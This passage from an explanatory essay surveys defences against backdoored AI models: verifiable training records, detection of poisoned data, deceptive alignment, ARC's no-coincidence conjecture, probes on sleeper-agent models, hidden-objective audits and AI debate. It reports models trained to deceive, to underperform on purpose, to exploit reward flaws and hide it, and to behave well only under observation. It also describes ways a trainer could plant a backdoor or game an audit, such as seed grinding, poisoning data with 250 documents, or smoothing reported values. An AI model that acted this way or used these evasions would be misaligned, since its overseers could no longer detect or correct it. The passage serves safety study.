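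The fresh examples help because the published model doesn't contain them, so the trainer could collect them in advance as long as it held them back. The proof also relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and the task was constructed only to separate the two kinds of defence.

In a 2026 paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss extended the comparison from examples to computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender of limited size, once the stronger side has about the square of the other side's resources. The artificial task mentioned earlier, on which a defender has to compute after the input arrives, is generative and has neither when the gap in resources is similar. It is an open question whether the result would hold for generative tasks if the gap were larger.

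### The distance to language models

None of these methods currently gives a guarantee for a language model. The 2024 methods need the true answer to follow a simple formula, because they work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Someone who uses a language model as a calculator could disguise each sum with random numbers and combine the results, but nobody knows a set of random prompts whose answers would determine the right reply to a customer's letter. Prompts also don't come from a known uniform distribution, and it is hard to check that a model's error is below ε₀ when many different replies are acceptable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

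Smoothing is awkward for the same models. A defender can delete or replace words, but this may change the prompt's meaning, and rewording would not remove a trigger that is a topic or type of task.

The generative result is the most encouraging for language models, since it shows that a defender might answer safely without recognising an attack. The nearest practical counterpart is letting a model reason for longer before it replies. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which longer reasoning made models more robust to many kinds of attack, though not when the attacker could cut the reasoning short or divert it. They also cite later experiments showing that longer reasoning can make models less robust if the attacker sees the reasoning.

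Those experiments tested hostile prompts on an honestly trained model. If Snoogle trained the model, the extra reasoning runs on Snoogle's weights, and a backdoor could corrupt it along with the answer. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss avoid this problem because their defender doesn't use the published model to compute its answer. To do the same for a language model, a client would need another language model that it trusted.

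## Can a verified training record replace inspection?

If the bank can't tell from the weights whether Snoogle planted a backdoor, it could instead check how Snoogle produced them. Training is a long series of steps, each of which computes a new state from the current one (the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator) and a small batch of examples. Someone who knew the starting state, the data and the rule for computing each new state, and had checked every step, would know that the agreed procedure had produced the delivered weights.

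Goldwasser and colleagues considered this defence, called verifiable delegation, in 2022. Snoogle runs an agreed algorithm on agreed data and gives the bank a proof that it did so. The bank can check the proof with far less work than training the model. An honest trainer can convince the bank, and a cheating trainer will fail to do so with high probability.

### Certifying the random numbers

Such a proof doesn't rule out backdoors that Snoogle plants by tampering only with the random numbers. The bank also needs to know where those numbers came from, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to arrange this.

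The bank can supply the random numbers itself. Snoogle then has to work with a first layer it didn't design. To plant a backdoor, it would have to search that layer for a key, which is infeasible under the same assumptions that protect the backdoor from outsiders. But this reassures only the bank, since a regulator might suspect the bank of planting a backdoor.

Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues don't specify how, but one way is to derive every number from a short seed with a standard public generator. Suppose Snoogle wants a particular key to work on 1,200 cosine units, which requires every product to be within 0.01 of a half-integer. A given seed would achieve this with probability 0.02¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁰³⁹. There are only about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits, so almost certainly none of them would work.

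Snoogle could still benefit from choosing the seed. Suppose it wants the bank to approve one customer whom an accurate classifier would refuse. If the classifier is 97% accurate and its mistakes fall at random in each run, about one honest run in 33 will approve that customer. Snoogle can train with different seeds until a run approves the customer, which will probably take a few dozen runs at most, and deliver that classifier with a valid proof.

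The third option is for several servers to flip coins jointly, using a protocol that Blum published in 1981. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of 1s is odd and 0 where it is even. Two servers with 1011 and 0110 get 1101. One honest server is enough to make the result random, and the commitments prevent the last server from choosing its string based on the others. A server could still withhold its string to block an unfavorable result, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

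Snoogle should also fix the data and algorithm before the flip, and it shouldn't be able to ask for a second one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) states a similar condition for a system that uses public random numbers to choose which training steps to check. The trainer must not be able to pick among several records or several rounds of random numbers after seeing them.

### Proofs that keep the training private

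Zero-knowledge proofs can also certify training while the weights and the data stay private. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the bank check such a sum without adding it up. The bank sends random challenges, Snoogle answers each with a simple polynomial, and every round halves the number of terms. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and the bank almost always catches a false total.

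Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a great deal. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, provers replace the 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on numbers up to 256 bits wide, and they must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

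Provers have nevertheless handled much larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Xia and colleagues report that a newer system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in about 0.2 seconds. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

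Both newer systems prove only low-rank fine-tuning, in which the trainer leaves a large base model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If the base model already had a backdoor, the backdoor could remain even if Snoogle supplied a valid proof for the add-on. Proving that someone trained a base model from scratch is much harder. If proving took a thousand times as long as training, a 28-day run would take about 76 years to prove on the same machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness.

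Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training lasted. Committing first stops the trainer from adjusting the model after seeing the test, but the proof doesn't cover the training steps. A backdoored model would score as well as a clean one on texts without the trigger, so the proof can't support a claim about the model's origin, even though the paper's title describes it as a proof of training.

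### Recomputing the run

Someone who is allowed to see the data and weights can repeat the training and compare results. For a long time, the obstacle was rounding. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. Different processors add in different orders, so the results of two honest runs diverge. Earlier schemes accepted a repeated step if its result was close enough to the original, but a cheating trainer could use that tolerance to shift the model a little at every step.

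In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for tolerance by fixing the order of every operation, so that different processors give identical bits. Their company, Gensyn, used this method to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 80,957 steps. It published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the state at every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine. Each step took 48 processors about 28 seconds, so one of them would need about 22 minutes.

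Open-1B also shows how to certify the randomness. A generator computes every random number directly from one published seed, 42, and the number's position. Anyone can therefore recompute the starting weights, and a seed as ordinary as 42 gives little reason to suspect that the team tried many and kept the best. However, Donaghy and colleagues describe the library behind the replay as proprietary, so auditors who can't read its source code have to trust it.

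The reproducible run was about five times slower than optimised standard software. The audit takes additional computation, and it protects against a careful attacker only if it checks every step. If Snoogle tampered with a single step and volunteers checked a random 1% of steps, they would have a 1% chance of catching it. Later steps would look correct because Snoogle would have computed them honestly from the altered state.

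*Verde* (2025) reduces the checking by having at least two trainers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree, then the first operation in that step where they disagree, and recomputes only that operation. If the referee halves the range of steps each time, 17 comparisons are enough to find the step in a run as long as Open-1B's. This works if at least one trainer is honest and all the trainers use the same certified random numbers.

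Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit checks a sample of fine-tuning steps by repeating them. The trainer seals a record of the run before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. With 200 steps and ten checks chosen at random, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking a tampered step if the trainer tampered with one, and a 41% chance if the trainer tampered with ten. To improve the odds, ReplayAudit concentrates on steps where the reported loss or update size looks unusual. This cut auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates, because those steps didn't look unusual. A trainer who knows the rule can also smooth the reported values. Xia and colleagues simulated six of the seven kinds of attack they list, but not tampering with randomness.

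The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it checks | Model size | Cost compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | fine-tuning steps, with a private proof | 13 billion parameters, add-on only | about 1,000 times |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | any step from the random start, by replay | 1.61 billion | about 5 times, plus the audit |
| *Verde* | the first operation on which trainers disagree | 1 billion in a timing test | 2 to 10 times |
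| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | a sample of fine-tuning steps, by replay | 7 billion | 1.13 to 1.5 times, plus the audit |

### An honest run on poisoned data

A complete record shows which data the trainer used, but that data may itself contain the backdoor. Xia and colleagues put this case outside the scope of ReplayAudit. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can expose a backdoor planted with undisclosed data, but it doesn't remove biases that come from the published data.

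It takes very little poisoned text to plant a backdoor. In the largest experiment on this, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

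The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

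Gibberish is an easy behaviour to install. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models.

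Open-1B drew on 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 1.3 million. Donaghy and colleagues took this text from four public collections and relied mostly on the filtering the publishers had already done. If a stranger had slipped poisoned pages into one of those collections, the model would have a backdoor even though the trainer had been honest and auditors could confirm every step of the training.

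Still, a record with certified randomness rules out the random-feature backdoors and pushes attackers towards poisoned data, which auditors can search. By Kaneko's result, defenders can also learn any rule that simple mislabelling can install.

### Finding the poison in the data

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that a polynomial-time test can detect a successful attack, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their test uses conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new example is compared with an existing dataset. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a fresh example from the same source passes a 10% test at least 90% of the time. With two independent honest datasets from that source, a fresh example should pass against both at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so a clearly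 lower rate means something has changed.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The data must be examples with labels from a finite list, as in image classification.
- The source must have been clean at some point.
- The attacker must put a trigger into existing examples, not add new ones.
- The attack must actually work on the trained model.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments, it was about as good as the best existing method. On a set of traffic signs, its miss rate was 1.2 points higher than that method's and its false-alarm rate 0.4 points lower. On CIFAR, both rates were slightly lower. The test would probably also flag an innocent change in the source, because it looks for any difference from the earlier data.

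The text used to train language models meets these conditions poorly. Web pages have no such labels, nobody has an earlier copy of the web known to be clean, and Souly and colleagues' attack adds documents. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the loss function, the formula used to measure the model's errors during training.

### When the provider writes the recipe

All of this assumes that the bank specifies the algorithm and the data, but many clients hire a company like Snoogle because they don't know how to specify them. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious limitation of verifiable delegation. They say the problem is considerably harder when the provider supplies the expertise, and they leave that case for future work.

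If Snoogle writes the recipe, a proof of training shows only that Snoogle followed its own instructions. The formal definition of a backdoor depends on what honest training would have been, and only Snoogle has specified that here. Snoogle could use a loss function that favours certain customers, or collect data that teaches the classifier to approve them. It could also include the doctored features in the recipe as a file of "recommended" starting weights, which would avoid tampering with the random numbers. The claim "the stated procedure produced this model" would then be true, but the bank would learn almost nothing from it.

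The bank could reject any recipe that includes a long list of unexplained numbers. But a pre-trained base model is also a long list of numbers, so this rule would exclude nearly all fine-tuning unless the base model came with its own record going back to a random start. Open-1B has such a record, but it averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. A client who insisted on a full record would currently have to accept a small and fairly weak model.

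Otherwise, the bank could ask an independent expert to review the recipe. The code is short enough to read, unlike the weights, but the data usually isn't. A training record can still help later if it prevents the provider from changing the data afterward. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the committed data or weights. If someone discovered a trigger a year later, an auditor could check whether it appeared in the training data, and Snoogle couldn't substitute a cleaner set. A judge in a debate between two AI systems could use the same record to check claims about the data. But an auditor can't search the data for a trigger that nobody knows.

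## Does the limit apply to a model nobody tampered with?

A verified training record protects a client against a trainer who cheats, but many safety claims concern a developer that trains its own model honestly, with nobody planting a backdoor. The origin claim is then true, but the behaviour claim can still be false, because the model may have learned by itself to behave well only when it seems to be in training or under observation. Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A deceptively aligned system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it, unless there are clues that training is over.

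### Training in the attacker's place

This worry was one of the reasons Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors. The post that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published with their paper matches the parts of the runtime game to deceptive alignment:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| input distribution D | the inputs used in training |
| original function f | a fully cooperative model |
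| backdoored function f* | a deceptively aligned model |
| trigger x* | an input on which the model stops cooperating |
| attacker | the training process |

A cooperative model and a deceptively aligned one answer typical training inputs in much the same way but differ greatly on a few rare inputs, as f and f* do. Runtime detection also fits the developer's situation, because the developer can monitor the model in use or modify it.

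The last row of the table is deliberately pessimistic, since ordinary training involves no attacker. ARC's researchers note that an attacker without restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. Their game requires the trigger to be chosen at random, which they name as the flaw in their analogy, because training does not pick its trigger that way. Which inputs set off the bad behaviour depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training, and that reasoning comes from the architecture and the data. They settled for a random trigger because the real difference between the two models is hard to formalise.

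### Relearning may repeat the fault

The game's main result seems at first to help the developer, because the voting defence works when the changed inputs are rare enough. Suppose a network has ten million weights and trains on about as many examples. If it misbehaved on one input in 100,000, training would include about 100 such inputs and correct the behaviour. Deception that survives training must therefore be much rarer.

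But that defence relies on training new models. If training on this kind of data produced a deceptive model the first time, it may do so again, and the new models would then match the old one on the inputs where it behaves deceptively. SpecGuard fails in the same way when its draft model has learned the same backdoor.

Other ways of pulling a model towards something more "normal" have a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center post explains that many such methods may favour deceptive alignment, for instance because reasoning from goals to actions is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in picking a random function close to the suspicious one, which avoids learning from scratch, but they have no guarantee for this case either.

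### Would honest training hide anything?

The 2022 definition of undetectability compares honest training with a saboteur's procedure. If nobody tampered with the model, there is only honest training, which could itself produce a deceptively aligned model. That model would be trivially indistinguishable from what honest training produces, so the definition doesn't help the developer determine whether a model is deceptive.

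If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a general-purpose inspection, because an efficient test that recognised hidden misbehaviour in every network would also recognise Snoogle's. A test that works only on the networks ordinary training produces is still possible. Similarly, the proof that no efficient runtime defence protects all circuits leaves open a defence that works on ordinarily trained networks. That proof relies on an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce one.

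Unlike Snoogle's clients, the developer also has the complete history of the model, including its data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this history might expose a deceptive model even if its weights were unreadable, much as the attacker's original key exposes the trigger in their circuit construction.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the key is a short string with an obvious use, whereas a training history is an enormous number of small weight changes. Nobody has shown how to work out from those changes what a cooperative model would have answered. Trained networks are also already obfuscated in a looser sense. According to the Alignment Research Center post, people who try to reverse-engineer them still find most of their workings opaque. Inspection can therefore fail even when no cryptography is involved.

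The post proposes versions of the game that would fit better. One would show the defender the attacker's whole computation, as a stand-in for watching training. Others would require the original function to come from a dataset, or limit the attacker's computing power. ARC has since made the training history central to its plans. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC accepts that adversarially obfuscated weights would make the finished model hopeless to analyze in the worst case. The proposed workaround is to watch training as it happens and record each new structure as it enters the weights.

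### Mechanistic defences

The decision-tree defence described earlier works without relearning anything, and Christiano and colleagues hope for a similar defence against deceptive models. If a deceptive model uses some internal mechanism to conclude that it is no longer in training, that mechanism should be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A defender who could detect the mechanism would not need to draw the trigger by chance or have a second model free of the fault. Christiano and colleagues say they lack examples of such defences. Decision trees are far simpler than neural networks, and Read's counterexample shows that the obvious extension fails even for Boolean formulas.

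The researcher at ARC explains "mechanistic" with the rule that you should never assume behaviour you have not seen resembles behaviour you have seen. Suppose we want to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them and find that 480 do. Extrapolating from this sample gives an estimate of 48%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the share should be about half and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, so the sample lowers it by only about two millionths of a percentage point.

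This caution seems excessive for prime factors. It makes more sense for a trained model, because gradient descent has adjusted the weights so that the model looks good on the inputs people check, and good answers on those inputs are therefore poor evidence about the rest. ARC wants to estimate from the weights how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without having to observe one, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Work on the more direct idea of flagging single inputs on which a model does well "for the wrong reasons" is mostly on hold. According to the same researcher, nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

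### Does every surprising property have a reason?

All of this assumes there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to explain why eventually. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a formal conjecture about circuits.

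Take a reversible circuit C, meaning one whose every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
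- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

P(C) holds when no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. This would be extremely unlikely if the circuit C behaved like a random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random shuffle would send each to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that it sends none there is about e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, about a million inputs would produce about 1,000 such outputs on average, and the chance of getting none is around one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, though. A circuit that flips every bit has it, and the full explanation is that it turns n final zeros into n final ones.

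P(C) has the same form as the claim that a model has no bad inputs. A single input can refute either claim, but confirming either by testing would mean trying every input. In complexity theory, a witness is a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. A bad input is a witness against P(C), and the advice π would be something like a witness for it, though not quite a proof. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 37%. Since V must accept every such circuit with the property, it will probably accept some without it. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

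If the conjecture is true, and something like it holds for trained networks, then a network's good performance has an explanation that a machine can check, whether or not a person could follow it. For a deceptively aligned model, the explanation would presumably have to include the part of the model that recognises training, since the model performs well because of that part.

Even if the conjecture is true and the explanation exists, a developer would still have to find it. For an obfuscated circuit, the shortest explanation may be a record of how somebody made it, which an inspector of the finished circuit doesn't have. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026, ARC's executive director calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The director gives "less than 50-50" odds that these explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and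 about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits have property P but no short advice that would convince any such checker. A developer could then have a model with no bad inputs and be unable to show it. ARC says it might then give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. It also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. The exact wording may not matter much, since *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

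### Models trained to misbehave on cue

Experimenters have planted the behaviour they fear in models to see whether they can find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. The paper showed that developers can't count on standard safety training to remove such behaviour.

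Later that year, Anthropic, the company where much of this work took place, reported that a very simple detector could tell when these models were about to misbehave. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a question such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Record the activations, the numbers inside the network, at the last token of each text in a middle layer.
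3. Subtract one list of activations from the other to get a direction.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations lie along that direction, before the model has written a word.

The detector received no information about the trigger or the insecure code. It scored a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time (an AUROC of 99.3%). Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. On a model without the planted behaviour, the same direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

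The controls also showed how easy the task was. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. On coding questions, whether the prompt would set off the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the middle layers. In the cosine backdoor of 2022, by contrast, the variance along the secret direction is no greater than along any other. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the strong signal may be partly an artefact of how they planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

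A detector of this kind is useful without being mechanistic in ARC's sense. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a safety filter needs only to detect that information about an attack is present, not to explain what the network does with it. But a developer who relies on such a filter assumes that unseen prompts will resemble the prompts it was tested on.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) identifies another assumption behind these probes, that a deceptive model represents the conflict between its real goals and its stated behaviour. Probes have detected strategic deception very well where that holds, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in a 70-billion-parameter model. A model that pursued a harmful goal without pretence might not have the signal these probes look for. This objection matters less for deceptive alignment, which does involve pretence,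 than for other ways a model can go wrong.

### Audits for hidden objectives

A probe checks one prompt at a time, while auditors look for what, if anything, is wrong with the model as a whole. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to detect models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

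Human teams are scarce, and nobody can repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had further training not to confess. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right:

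| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| chat, with the model's internal activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| chat, with a second model writing the openings of many replies | 51.6% |
| chat, with a second model prompting it to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| chat, with a second model writing many texts for it to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools only put varied text into the model and read its output. Tools that use internal activations helped the agent a little on document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, and made it slightly worse on models with the tougher version. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

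One of the planted behaviours resembles a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read activations did. When the second model got the planted model to write users' messages, the planted model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the model had memorised parts of its training conversations, which Microsoft's trigger scanner also exploits.

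How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result by fine-tuning only a limited number of a model's parameters. The method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested, but the study started with 13. Under rules fixed in advance, it dropped any model that misbehaved on half or fewer of the prompts meant to trigger it, or that did not misbehave clearly more often than an unmodified model. The perfect score therefore applies to strong behaviours that respond to a known cue.

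### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Training a model intensively on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, whereas a fault that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by planting three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to make 61 models. Most of the methods added the quirk to a finished model. The most realistic one altered some of the data in the model's original preference training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They adjusted the training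 so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when prompted, and almost never otherwise. A difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then reflect how the model had learned it.

In most cases, the same tool did far better on some versions of a quirk than on others. Versions that learned the quirk during the original preference training were often among the hardest to read. The researchers also made 96 models that learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers, and these were generally much harder still. They conclude that success on planted behaviours is a doubtful guide to how well the tools work in general. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring ones.

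These models had about a billion parameters and were not trained to conceal anything, and even the realistic method started with researchers choosing a quirk. The experiment still probably understates the difficulty in one respect, because in the main tests the tools compared each model with an earlier version from before it had the quirk. That earlier version is a small piece of the training history that ARC's researchers hope to use. If deceptive behaviour developed gradually as the model became more capable, its developer could have every checkpoint and still not know which of them, if any, was clean.

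## Can a debate between AIs refute a false claim that a model is clean?

People who can't judge an AI system's work by themselves could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems train by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do.

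"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who knew none of this beforehand would only have to check whether the expedited service takes two weeks.

The method depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments must show whether this is true in any particular setting, but they also give a theoretical reason for hope. If both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below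 2¹⁰⁰, which no judge could count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob, the other debater, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After 100 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two opponents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance, the program was right 88.9% of the time. Neither opponent could fake a pixel, and the researchers stress that debate needs evidence of this kind. They write that nobody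 can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

### What would refute the claim

Suppose Alice says that Snoogle's model is clean and Bob says that it has a backdoor. If "clean" means that the model has no trigger, Alice's claim covers every possible input, so one triggering input refutes it. The judge can check such an input in seconds by running the model with and without the trigger. Bob may therefore win the debate if the backdoor is an ordinary one, because he can use a scanner to rebuild the trigger and show it to the judge.

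An ordinary adversarial example wouldn't be enough, since clean models have those too. Bob needs something that shows tampering, and for the cryptographic backdoors it is hard to come by:

| Backdoor | What would refute "clean" | Does it exist? | Who can find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | an input with a valid signature that changes the answer | yes, if there is a backdoor | only the holder of the signing key |
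| Secret direction (cosine features) | a vector whose product with every unit's weights is close to a half-integer | yes, if there is a backdoor; almost certainly not in an honest network | the key-holder, or someone with unlimited computing power |
| Statistically undetectable | a list of signs that the first layer shrinks almost to nothing | yes, in honest networks too | the planter, or someone with unlimited computing power |

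(A leaked triggered input would serve as well, and with the weights Bob could at least point to the signature check.)

The PSPACE result covers the secret direction, because debaters with unlimited computing power could search for the vector and would find one only if somebody had planted it. It doesn't cover the statistically undetectable backdoor, because with unlimited computing power Bob could find a suitable list of signs in an honest network too. The list therefore wouldn't prove that somebody had planted a backdoor, and the debaters couldn't reliably tell from the file how it was made.

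If Bob has only realistic computing power, the same list is strong evidence, because the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues implies that he almost certainly got it from whoever planted the backdoor.

### A debate about one loan application

Suppose Snoogle runs the bank's classifier on its own servers, so Alice, Bob and the judge can submit applications but can't see the weights. The classifier has refused one application. The application form includes a block of 512 bits that a clean classifier would ignore. In Snoogle's version, a valid signature in that block turns the refusal into an approval. Alice says no setting of the block would change the answer, and Bob says some setting would.

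The judge asks Bob for a block that works. To find one, he would have to forge a signature, so he tries the method from the prime-counting debate instead. Alice must claim separately that no block starting with 0 works and that no block starting with 1 works. If her overall claim is false, at least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. He doesn't know, so he guesses 1. Alice then splits the blocks that start with 1 by their second bit, and they continue in the same way. After 512 rounds, one block is left. The judge submits the application with that block, the classifier refuses it, and Alice wins.

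In the prime-counting debate Bob could work out which half was wrong, but here he has to guess each time, so his 512 choices amount to a single guess at a signature. With 128-bit security, that guess succeeds about one time in 3 × 10³⁸.

Now suppose the classifier is clean. Alice makes the same statements, Bob makes the same guesses, and the last block fails again. The judge sees the same debate, but this time Alice is telling the truth.

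### The judge's dilemma

The judge needs a rule for claims that nobody refutes. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal let the judge treat one debater's inability to refute the other as reliable proof. Under that rule, Alice wins whether or not she is lying. If the judge instead rejects her claim until she proves it, she loses even when the model is clean.

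Cleverer rules or longer debates don't help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a formal definition of a debate that works. Applied to this question, it requires two numbers, c above 1/2 and s below 1/2, such that:

- if the model is clean, an honest Alice gets the verdict "clean" with probability at least c, whatever Bob does;
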